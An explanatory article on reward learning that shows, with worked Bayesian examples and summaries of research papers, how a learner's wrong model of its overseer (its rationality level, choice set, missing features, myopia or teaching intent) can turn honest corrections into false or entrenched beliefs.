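# When honest corrections strengthen a learner's wrong model of its overseer

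## How a learner turns a correction into a belief

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system works out what a person wants from what she does and says, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote down. The system, here called the learner, might be a robot arm or a chatbot. The person it should serve, called the overseer, often corrects it by pushing the arm aside, picking the better of two answers, or saying no. To learn from these corrections, the learner must assume something about what leads her to make them. If that assumption is wrong, a sincere and accurate correction can teach the learner something false.

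*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which a robot arm carries a cup past a person. She wants more room, so she pushes the arm away from her body. She means the push, and it is the right correction for what she wants. But the arm's designers let it represent only her preference for the cup's height above the table, not for its distance from her. Her push also happens to lower the arm, so the arm infers that she wants the cup lower and carries it lower for the rest of the task. If the arm already wrongly favored that conclusion, her push makes it more confident.

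### The feedback model

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the overseer wants them. The learner does not know hers. It holds a list of candidates and gives each a probability, and those probabilities are what "belief" means here. Bayes' rule tells it how to revise them. The belief in a candidate after some feedback is proportional to the belief before, times the probability that the overseer would have given that feedback if the candidate were right:

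P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

Here r is a candidate reward function, c is the feedback, and ∝ means the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. P(r) is the prior, the learner's belief in r before the feedback, and P(r | c) is the posterior, its belief in r afterward.

The term P(c | r) is the feedback model, the learner's assumption about how likely the overseer is to give each piece of feedback, given what she wants. A correction can change the learner's belief only through this term. With two candidates for what she wants, only the ratio of the feedback's probabilities under them matters. If the feedback is three times as likely under the first candidate as under the second, the odds in favour of the first triple. If it is equally likely under both, the odds stay the same.

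There is always some misspecification, meaning a mismatch between the feedback model and how the overseer really gives feedback. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, so nobody should expect a robot's designer to supply one. They therefore ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong conclusion or a badly wrong one.

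The usual feedback model is Boltzmann rationality. It treats feedback as a choice from a set of options, the choice set C, and assumes that the overseer picks better options exponentially more often:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

The number β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes close to picking the best option every time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason for the exponential form. If we know only that a chooser gets within some margin of the best option on average, this distribution adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β.

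Researchers often choose β out of habit. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work tended to leave β out, which sets it to 1, or to fix one value for every kind of feedback. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still describes reward learning as typically starting from the assumption that the teacher is optimal or noisily optimal.

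Jeon and colleagues also showed that the formula can be applied to almost any human signal. Their framework, reward-rational choice, treats the signal as a choice that roughly maximises reward. It requires the set of options the person could have chosen from and a translation of each option into robot behaviour. The translation is needed because a reward function scores behaviour and cannot score a shove or a sentence directly.

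| Feedback | What the overseer chooses from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on show | The routes themselves |
| Demonstration | Every route she could have shown | The routes themselves |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given | The planned route, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Order in words | Every instruction she might have used | Any route that fits the words, all equally likely |
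| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |

What a learner infers from a correction depends heavily on the choice set, meaning the options it thinks the overseer chose from. A robot that stands still has obeyed the order "Do not go into the water", but an overseer who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The robot can infer this only if it thinks "stand still" was among the instructions she considered. When the overseer compares two options, the learner knows what both were. For most other feedback it has to guess the alternatives, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may guess wrong and infer a worse reward function.

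### One correction, worked through

A learner chooses between two options, A and B. The overseer values A at 1 and B at 0, while the rival hypothesis reverses these values. The learner gives the true values a probability of 10%, so it chooses B, and the overseer corrects it to A.

Suppose the learner's feedback model has β = 2. The chance that the overseer picks A is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or 88%, under the true hypothesis and 12% under the rival. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088 for the true hypothesis and 0.90 × 0.12 = 0.107 for the rival. After rescaling, the true hypothesis has a probability of about 45%. With β = 0.5, the two chances are 62% and 38%, and the same correction raises the probability of the true hypothesis from 10% to only about 15%.

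In this example each correction multiplies the odds by exp(β), so four corrections at β = 0.5 shift the odds as much as one at β = 2. A learner that acts on the hypothesis it finds more probable switches to A after two corrections at β = 2 and after five at β = 0.5.

Either value of β can be right, depending on the overseer. If she really does pick the worse option 38% of the time, she has given weak evidence, and 15% is the correct conclusion. The 15% is too low only if she is more reliable than that.

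Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot estimate β to set it too low rather than too high, because a learner that overrates its overseer mistakes her errors for what she wants. But their argument that a low β still works well when the overseer makes no errors assumes that the learner has no initial leaning. The learner here starts at odds of nine to one against the truth, and with a low β its beliefs still depend mostly on those starting odds.

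### Entrenchment

Entrenchment means that the learner holds its false belief at least as firmly after honest corrections as it did before. In an honest correction, the overseer sincerely reports what they think of the learner's behaviour. Such a correction can fail in three ways, which differ in how close they come to entrenchment.

The belief may move the right way but too little, as in the example where the overseer is reliable and the learner assumes β = 0.5. The false belief drops from 90% to about 85%, so this is not strictly entrenchment. It becomes entrenchment at β = 0, where the learner expects the same feedback whatever the overseer wants, so no number of corrections changes its belief. Even when β is well above 0, the overseer may see no difference, because the learner keeps doing B.

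A correction can also change a different belief from the one that was wrong, as happened with the arm holding the cup. The standard update compares the route she pushed the arm onto with the route it had planned, and shifts each feature's weight in proportion to the difference in that feature. A feature missing from the list gets no shift, so the arm keeps its error about her personal space and gains a new one about the table.

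Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push a real robot arm to correct one thing at a time. Even when that thing was absent from the arm's model, the features in the model changed by amounts that were far from negligible. They then had 12 participants correct two versions of the arm while it learned. One version learned in full from every push. The other learned less from a push when a much easier one would have produced the same change in the features it knew, since the person was then probably trying to correct something else. Where the model lacked the relevant feature, the second version ended up significantly closer to the behaviour people wanted. Where the model had it, the two did about equally well. The same people corrected both versions, so the difference came from the arm's assumptions about them. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) observes that a robot that treats every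 aspect of a correction as intended will learn things that its overseer must then undo with further corrections.

Finally, the belief can move the wrong way. Suppose, in the example above, that A is out of the overseer's reach and her real choice is between B and a third option, C, worth −1. She picks B, sincerely and correctly. But the learner does not know about C and assumes that she turned down A. With β = 2, it divides the odds on the truth by exp(2), and the probability it gives the truth falls from 10% to about 1.5%. With β = 0.5, that probability falls only to about 6%. A higher β makes the learner respond more strongly to a correction even when it has misread it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) reports this kind of reversal in a simulation where a robot inferred the opposite of the truth from a sincere choice between two bad routes.

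The feedback in all of these cases is honest. If the overseer in the last example were asked again whether she prefers B to C, she would give the same answer.

Random noise is also a different problem from a wrong feedback model. A single slip by the overseer can mislead any learner, but if the feedback model has the rate of slips right, feedback moves the odds towards the truth on average, however noisy the overseer is, and more of it helps. More feedback isn't guaranteed to help when the feedback model is wrong. If the overseer makes the same honest choice of B over C a second time, the probability the learner assigns to the truth drops to 0.2%. The learner can find it hard to tell the two problems apart. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, concede that even a robot built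 to detect misspecification can mistake it for slight noise, since each input may fit some hypothesis reasonably well even though no hypothesis fits them all.

Even a learner with the right feedback model should update slowly when the evidence is weak, so slow learning alone doesn't show that a belief is moving too little. A better test is to compare the learner with a second one that has the same prior and the right feedback model. If the first lags behind the second after the same corrections, it is not using all the evidence they provide.

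### Feedback models that nobody wrote down

In the cases so far, a designer chose the formula, and anyone could look up the value of β. A trained network can instead absorb a feedback model from its data. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) combines learned and designed parts. The researchers trained a small network on human data to predict what a teacher valued from the teacher's words and the behaviour they referred to, then fed each prediction into an ordinary Bayesian update with a fixed noise level. Before training, they had to remove some of the games with positive scores, because otherwise the network would have learned to expect positive feedback by default. That expectation would also have been a feedback model, but a wrong one that wasn't written anywhere in the code.

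Large language models are further from the formula. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models from 2024 and early 2025 recommended one of three flights to a simulated user over five rounds. After each round the user told the model whether it had chosen correctly and which flight was right, so every correction was honest and accurate. On new sets of flights, Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds, where guessing gives 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and an ideal Bayesian learner from 58% to 81%. Extending the exchange to 30 rounds brought no meaningful improvement, so slow learning is an unlikely explanation. The result does not establish that these models had a wrong feedback model, because they may have had almost none and simply failed to draw the inference.

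Gemma's score after five rounds rose to 76% when Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned it to imitate the ideal learner's recommendations, including its early mistakes. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the fine-tuned model with linear probes, which are simple readouts fitted to a network's internal activity. From its middle layers they recovered the prior, the posterior and an approximation of the update between them. They found none of these in the original model. Altering the encoded belief partly changed the recommendations, so the network does make some use of what the probes recover. The fine-tuned model presumably picked up the ideal learner's assumptions as well. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the ideal learner scores each hypothesis by whether it is compatible with the user's choice,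 which amounts to a very high β.

Ordinary training may also lead a model to expect people to be more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked 2024 models to predict which of two gambles people would take, and compared the answers with real choices on nearly 10,000 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble with the higher expected value", compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The study didn't test corrections, but a model with this expectation would tend to read a careless correction as a deliberate one. People make much the same mistake about each other. When GPT-4o inferred strangers' preferences from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges.

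## When the Boltzmann model of the overseer is wrong

The Boltzmann model accounts for only one human failing, random error. Real people also don't plan far enough ahead, overlook options and misjudge how machines move. A designer who knows this still has to use some model, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads the learner to a nearly right reward function. If it doesn't, the designer could keep improving the model with no assurance that the learner is getting closer to what the overseer wants.

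### Small errors in the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one theorem supporting each answer. Their learner uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means it watches the overseer perform a task and then picks the reward function under which her behaviour was most likely. They measure the error in the learner's model of the overseer by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the actions she takes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the model is exact.

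The pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as choosing how hard to push. For any set of observed actions and any size of model error, however small, there is a possible overseer whose true reward function is far from the one the learner infers. This overseer stays within that error of the model in every situation, and the observed actions are the ones they are most likely to take. The squared distance between the true and inferred reward functions is more than half the largest the task allows.

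In Hong and colleagues' example, the overseer picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden parameter θ determines whether she prefers low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). She follows the Boltzmann model with one exception. When θ is almost 0, she is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from a tiny interval next to 1. A learner that sees her pick 1 infers that θ is near 1, when it is actually almost 0. Yet the KL divergence is still small because the interval is so narrow. If it is a trillionth wide, about one choice in a thousand falls inside it, and the divergence is only about 0.02.

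The same figures may explain why Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice. The overseer must behave strangely at exactly the points the learner happens to observe, and normally at points close by. In this example, a choice she makes once in a thousand times misleads the learner, and more observations would gradually correct the error.

The optimistic theorem rests on an assumption called strong log-concavity. Fix one action and plot the logarithm of its probability as θ varies. The assumption requires the curve to form a single hill that bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then bounded:

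average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence

Halving the model's error therefore halves the theorem's upper bound on the squared reward error. The bound holds because a slight change to a sharply curved hill cannot move its peak far. If the hill is nearly flat, c is small and the peak can move a long way.

Roughly, log-concavity means that once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it doesn't become more likely again as θ rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never turn them towards vanilla. A single Boltzmann choice from a fixed list has this property whenever rewards are weighted sums of features, although the probability curve flattens where the overseer picks the same option nearly every time.

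Tasks with several steps can break the log-concavity assumption, because the value of a step depends on the best route that follows it, and that route can change with θ. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid. From the centre, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. When a learner sees the overseer go up, the likelihood of θ therefore has two peaks, and a slight error in the learner's model of the overseer can move its estimate from one peak to the other. The overseer in this example is close to optimal, so near-optimal behaviour does not guarantee log-concavity.

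Hong and colleagues also apply their theorem to two common biases. One is a mistaken idea of the world's dynamics, or how actions lead to results. The other is myopia, which they represent with the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. At a rate of 0.98, a reward one step away is worth 98% of the same reward now. In both cases the model error grows at most in proportion to the bias, but the multiplier can be very large. For an error about dynamics, with five actions and a discount rate of 0.98, as in their grids, it is 25,000 times the largest reward. Such a loose bound rules out very little, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

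In three small grids, a simulated overseer could stop at a waypoint worth 1 point or continue past lava to a more valuable goal, with a 30% chance of slipping at each move. Some overseers underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were myopic. The learner assumed they were noisily optimal and had to infer the goal's value. The error in its inferred value rose steadily with the error in its model of the overseer, but less than proportionally.

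Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the ten players, then gave the learner a series of player models ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation itself. The learner's error shrank as the model got closer to the imitation, and there was no sign that a small mistake in the model could cause a large mistake in the inferred reward.

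These results are encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number in each test. With more unknowns, the same behaviour has more possible explanations.

### Errors the Boltzmann model can and cannot absorb

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. They object to comparing reward functions by the distance between their parameters. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing what anyone should do, and a reward function with tiny values lies very close to its negative, although the two rank all behaviour in opposite orders. They therefore use a distance based on the rankings, which is 0 when two reward functions rank all behaviour identically, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 when the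 two functions are largely unrelated.

By this standard, an error in β does no harm. The Boltzmann formula contains β only as a multiplier of the reward, so a learner that assumes β = 1 can fit an overseer whose β is 2 by doubling every reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves this for a learner with unlimited data and a free choice of reward function. A learner with a handful of corrections and a fixed list of candidates can't rescale the rewards to compensate, which is why a low β kept the earlier learner on option B for longer.

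The 2023 paper also gives a weaker condition. Suppose that in every situation the overseer's most frequent action is a best one, and that she takes every other action at least occasionally. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will then infer a reward function that gets the best behaviour right, even if it misranks the rest. This guarantee does not hold for a learner that assumes a perfectly optimal overseer.

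A small change in the discount rate, however, can change which route is best. Suppose that the learner assumes a rate of 0.90, and that a traveller can go straight to her destination or stop on the way. Adding 900 points to any reward function for reaching the stop, and subtracting 1,000 for going on from there, doesn't change her behaviour at that rate, because the later loss counts as 900. The learner therefore can't tell from her behaviour which of the two reward functions she has. At a rate of 0.89, the loss counts as only 890, so stopping gains 10 points. If the other rewards are worth about 1 point each, those 10 points determine which way she goes.

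Bringing the assumed discount rate closer to the true one does not help, because larger numbers can always make up for a smaller gap. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two rates differ at all, nothing guarantees a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward function and the real one, so the two functions may have almost nothing to do with each other. In 2023 they had presumed that a nearly right rate would lead to nearly right behaviour.

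The same goes for beliefs about dynamics. In another of their examples, the overseer acts on a slippery floor, where the command "right" moves a robot straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these movements. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. The command is worth 1 point on average under both, so the overseer gives it equally readily under either. But on a floor with good grip, where the robot always moves straight, the command is worth 1 point under the first function and −1 under the second.

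These mismatches are common because people often misunderstand physics. Hong and colleagues cite studies showing that people underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance events. Someone who pushes a heavy robot arm expecting it to stop at once is acting on different dynamics from those in the robot's model. Using another formula for human behaviour would not remove the problem. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate extend the result to any behaviour determined by the values of the available actions, where each value assumes the best choices afterwards.

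These theorems are consistent with the positive result of Hong and colleagues, who assume that exactly one reward function best fits the overseer's behaviour. In all of Skalse and Abate's examples, a second reward function fits equally well. Skalse and Abate also require a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, including one that gives 900 points for a stop and deducts 1,000 afterwards. A learner that never considers such functions may be safe. The 2023 paper gives the example of a learner that considers only reward functions that reward a single step in the whole task, in which case the discount rate no longer affects which behaviour is best. Hong and colleagues' grids were similarly restricted, since only the value of the goal was unknown.

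But restricting the candidates helps only if the overseer's true reward function is still among them, and a shorter list is more likely to leave out something she cares about.

### Short-sighted overseers

A myopic overseer can fail even the forgiving condition that the action she takes most often is the best one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a learner treats such a person as Boltzmann-rational. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the learner's estimate against it.

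They started from the Bellman equation, which values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what can follow. They altered one part of the equation at a time to produce eight departures from perfect rationality, including optimism, loss aversion and three forms of myopia. They tested these in 20 randomly generated worlds with 64 candidate reward functions each, in a grid of slippery ice and in a driving simulation. When the learner treated the biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it did so badly that it could have done better by ignoring them and keeping its prior.

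Chan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a grid that has one reward near the person and another farther away. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the distant reward, so she heads for the near one. The Boltzmann learner assumes she weighed both and infers that the near reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

Suppose the distant reward is worth 4 to her and the near one 1, while the rival hypothesis reverses these values. With β = 1, and ignoring delay, each trip to the near reward multiplies the odds in favor of the rival hypothesis by exp(3), or about 20. If she stopped a robot on its way to the distant reward and sent it to the near one, the effect would be the same. Her correction would be sincere, though mistaken by her own standards, and each repetition would make the robot more confident in the false hypothesis.

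The damage comes from the learner's mistaken model of the person, since short-sighted planning can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. The driving simulation had four candidate preferences, so the learner initially gave the true one a probability of 25%. When the driver planned three steps ahead and the learner knew it, that probability typically rose to about 50%. When she planned seven steps ahead, it stayed at 25%, because she merged into traffic in much the same way whatever speed she preferred. The short-sighted driver revealed her preference because she swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed.

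In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did better than the Boltzmann learner. Some of the simulated people were myopic because they ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and others because they discounted the future too steeply. A learner that assumed the wrong one of these two forms of myopia still did better than the Boltzmann learner.

Skalse and Abate's theorem that a learner can tolerate no error in the discount rate concerns the worst case over all reward functions. Chan and colleagues measured average performance in simulations where the learner chose from at most 64 reward functions, so their results don't contradict the theorem. For a designer with a limited set of candidate reward functions, the simulations are the better guide, and they support modelling a known bias even crudely.

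### Options the overseer never considered

The short-sighted person in the grid never really considered the distant reward. Even when the overseer plans well, a learner can be wrong about her choice set, the options she considered. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has two packets, but she notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging and fewer peanuts, and buys it. A robot that thinks she compared both packets infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A similar error can arise when raters see only part of what a chatbot did.

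If the overseer picks something the robot thought impossible, the robot can tell that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore study cases in which her choice looks possible to the robot. They sort these cases into five classes, according to whether the best option was open to her and how the robot's assumed choice set differs from her real one. The letter A means the best option was open to her, and B means only the robot thought it was.

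| Class | Best option | Robot's assumed choice set | Effect on the robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In both sets | Lacks some of her options | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | In both sets | Has all her options and some extra | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | In both sets | Lacks some of her options and has some extra | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only in the robot's set | Has all her options and some extra | Usually too low | 0.228 |
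| B3 | Only in the robot's set | Lacks some of her options and has some extra | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

The figures come from simulations in four grids, each 20 squares by 20, with lava of varying intensity and a goal worth 2 points in the far corner. The robot knew what the goal was worth but not how the overseer felt about lava or about each extra step. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets in each grid, giving 24 cases per class. The simulated overseer demonstrated the best route in her own set. The robot then updated its belief twice, once with its assumed set and once with hers, and planned a route from each belief. Regret is the value lost by acting on the first belief instead of the second. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes moves the robot's belief closer to the truth.

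The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, about half the total for all 24 cases. The highest regret was 1.2 in A3 and 1.6 in B2.

B3 is so dangerous because it is the only class in which the overseer's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In A3 she picked the best option of all, so the robot's set can't contain anything better. In B2 the robot's set includes everything she actually rejected, so it contains something worse than her choice, provided she had at least two options. In B3 the robot's set may include every better option and none of the worse ones. The earlier example, in which the overseer picked B over C but the learner thought she had turned down A, belongs to this class.

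One of Freedman and colleagues' examples shows that a robot's inference depends on which options it thinks the overseer rejected. The overseer dislikes both lava and long routes, but she has only two routes available, both poor, and picks the one with slightly less lava. A B2 robot thinks she could have taken the other poor route or some better ones, so it correctly infers that she dislikes lava but wrongly infers that she likes long routes. A B3 robot thinks she chose from a set in which her route is the longest and has the most lava, so it concludes that she wants as much of both as possible.

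Errors about the choice set can also cancel out. Suppose an A1 case and an A2 case are mirror images, with the robot's set and the overseer's set swapped. Let V(X) be the value the robot achieves when it interprets the overseer's choice using the set X. If her real set is H and the robot assumes R, the regret is V(H) − V(R). After the swap it is V(R) − V(H), so the two regrets add up to zero. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero whenever the overseer would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its mirror image.

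Designers have little reason to count on this, because they are more likely to assume too large a set of options than too small a one. They can easily list everything a person could do, but it is hard to know what she overlooked. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large set, since it makes A2 more likely and B3 less so. They also note that regret in A2 tended to be negative, but an average of −0.04 over 24 cases that varied by about 0.5 is indistinguishable from zero. The better argument for a large set is that it will probably include the options she really rejected, which makes a complete reversal unlikely.

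A large set can still mislead the robot. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that end at the goal, because people naturally expect a task to finish at its goal. The robot's set held all of her routes plus one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. She had to demonstrate a long route through some lava. The robot assumed she had rejected the lava-free route, and its regret was 0.666, about three times the average for B2.

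### Concepts the learner lacks

A learner may also be unable to represent what the overseer cares about. The robot arm that carried a cup past a person had no feature for its distance from her, so it attributed her push to the height of the cup. If her push moved the cup 20 centimetres further away from her and 5 centimetres lower, an arm with both features could attribute the push mostly to distance, but this one detects only the drop. Rescaling can undo the error from a wrong β, but not this one, because no weight on height can represent a preference for more distance. The same gap affects whether a robot should obey an order that makes no sense to it.

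The arm cannot identify the missing feature, but it can detect that its explanation fits her correction poorly. If she had wanted the cup lower, she would probably have pushed it straight down. A learner can use this poor fit by treating β as unknown and inferring it along with the reward.

Suppose the arm assigns a 50% probability to her wanting the cup lower and 50% to her wanting it higher. In its model, she can push the cup straight down, straight up, or sideways and slightly down. These pushes are worth 1, −1 and 0.2 to her if she wants the cup lower, and the signs are reversed if she wants it higher. She pushes it sideways. With β fixed at 5, the probability of that push is 1.8% if she wants the cup lower and 0.25% if she wants it higher. Both probabilities are tiny, but the arm's update depends only on their ratio, so its belief that she wants the cup lower rises from 50% to 88%.

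Now suppose the learner also considers β = 0, where her pushes don't depend on height, and gives β = 0 and β = 5 equal prior probability. At β = 0 all three pushes are equally likely, so the sideways push has a probability of 33%, far higher than under either hypothesis about height at β = 5. The learner becomes 97% sure that β = 0, and its belief that she wants the cup lower rises only to 51%.

Bobu and colleagues built their 2020 method for demonstrations and physical corrections on this idea. The robot estimates how well the best reward function it can represent explains what the person did, and it learns less from her when the fit is poor. They call this estimate situational confidence. Their earlier robot arm, which learned less from needlessly hard pushes, worked on the same principle.

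The method can keep the arm from learning a false lesson, but it doesn't teach the arm what she wants. In the example, the arm no longer lowers the cup, but it still passes too close to her and will do so again after her next push. The method can also miss the problem. If she had happened to push the cup away and straight down, the hypothesis that she wants it lower would have explained her push almost perfectly at β = 5, and the arm would have learned the false lesson with full confidence.

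A low β also doesn't show why the person's behaviour fits the model so badly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks at people who demonstrate a task with uneven care. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let its distance from a laptop vary. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

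Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own β:

P(route) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(route)), summing over every feature i

The demonstrations depend only on the product of βᵢ and θᵢ, so a careless demonstration of something important looks the same as indifference. Suppose she cares equally about keeping the cup upright and protecting the laptop, with a weight of 1 each, but her β is 2 for the first and 0.2 for the second. A robot that assumes β = 2 for both infers weights of 1 and 0.1. Skalse and Abate's reassuring result about β does not apply, because this error changes the proportions between rewards instead of rescaling them all together. The robot will therefore carry coffee close to the laptop whenever that makes it slightly easier to keep the cup upright.

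More demonstrations of the same kind would not settle the matter, so the robot asks the person about features she may have neglected. To find them, it measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, since people tend to hold steady the things they attend to. What counts as a lot of variation differs between features, so the researchers simulate many robots in advance, some pursuing a given feature and others ignoring it, and record how much it varies in each case. The robot uses these records, along with a language model's judgement of which features matter for the task, to estimate which set of features the person most probably neglected. It then tells her, for example, that it is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it gives each set more weight on the features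 she was attending to at the time.

Merker and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm and with people teaching a real one. The robot recovered the person's reward function significantly better when it made targeted requests than when it asked about random features or just collected more demonstrations. People also gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the feature than when they had no guidance or only watched what the robot did.

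However, the robot can ask only about features already on its list. It could ask the coffee carrier about the laptop because distance to the laptop was one of its features. The arm that carried the cup past a person had no feature for her personal space, so it could not have asked about that. Merker and colleagues note that language models can now propose features from a description of the task, which should make missing features rarer.

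## Literal and pedagogic readings of the same correction

People often behave differently once they know someone is learning from them. Merker and colleagues' robot relied on this when it asked for help with a particular feature. But a learner can't always tell whether a person is teaching or just doing the task, and the same action can mean different things in each case.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it does more harm to mistake a teacher for someone who isn't teaching or to mistake someone who isn't teaching for a teacher. A literal overseer simply acts on what she wants, and a literal learner assumes its overseer is literal. A pedagogic overseer chooses her actions to teach a literal learner what she wants, and a pragmatic learner assumes its overseer is pedagogic.

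In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to work out, from watching its overseer walk once, whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is off limits, both the literal and the pedagogic overseer take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, the literal overseer is equally likely to take either, because both suit her. The pedagogic overseer always takes the grass, because only that choice shows the robot that grass is allowed.

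Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees her take the pavement. A literal overseer would do this every time if the grass were off limits and half the time if it were fine, so the literal learner becomes 67% sure that it is off limits. The pragmatic learner becomes certain, because a teacher with no objection to the grass would have walked on it. Each conclusion is correct if the overseer is the kind the learner assumes. If she is the other kind, the literal learner is less sure than it should be and the pragmatic learner is too sure. When a literal overseer has no objection to the grass, there is an even chance that her first walk will convince a pragmatic learner that the grass is off limits.

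If an overseer moves a robot off a busy road and onto the pavement when the grass was just as close, a pragmatic learner will take this as a warning about the grass, even though she may only have meant to get the robot off the road.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, had earlier given a formula for the pedagogic overseer:

P(d | r) ∝ P_literal(r | d)^α

Here d is a demonstration, r is what she wants, and P_literal(r | d) is how strongly a literal learner would believe in r after seeing d. The exponent α measures how hard she tries to pick the most informative demonstration. When the grass is fine, walking on it would make a literal learner certain that it is fine, while walking on the pavement would make the learner only 33% sure. At α = 1 she therefore takes the grass 75% of the time, and this approaches 100% as α grows. A pragmatic learner applies Bayes' rule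 with this formula as its feedback model.

### Why one mistake is worse than the other

Milli and Dragan proved that the pragmatic learner's mistake is the worse one in any game where both sides receive the same payoff. This covers assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows. Let U(learner, overseer) be the average payoff of a pairing, where the average runs over everything the overseer might want, weighted by how likely each possibility is. The proof takes three lines:

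1. U(pragmatic, pedagogic) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic), because the pragmatic learner responds in the best possible way to a pedagogic overseer.
2. U(literal, pedagogic) ≥ U(literal, literal), because the pedagogic overseer does at least as well with a literal learner as the literal overseer does.
3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(pragmatic, literal), because the literal learner responds in the best possible way to a literal overseer.

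Together these rank a pragmatic learner with a literal overseer last. The proof allows the overseer to be irrational in any way, provided that her teaching leaves a literal learner no worse off than if she had not tried to teach. It makes a much stronger assumption about the learner, which must respond perfectly to the kind of overseer it assumes it has.

The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the pairings are, and some may tie. A designer who doesn't know which kind of overseer to expect needs this information, because a pragmatic learner could gain more from teachers than it loses with other overseers.

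### What happened when people taught

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Some squares were orange, purple or cyan, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points a step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe. One group just played for points. The other group also expected a second person to watch them, work out which colours were safe, and then play on a different grid. The second person's points would be added to the demonstrator's bonus.

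The teaching group behaved much as the formula predicts. They took detours to cross several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them to show that they were safe. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 in the other group, and won about as many points as that group did. An ordinary literal algorithm learned the reward function better from their demonstrations than from the other group's, which agrees with the ranking.

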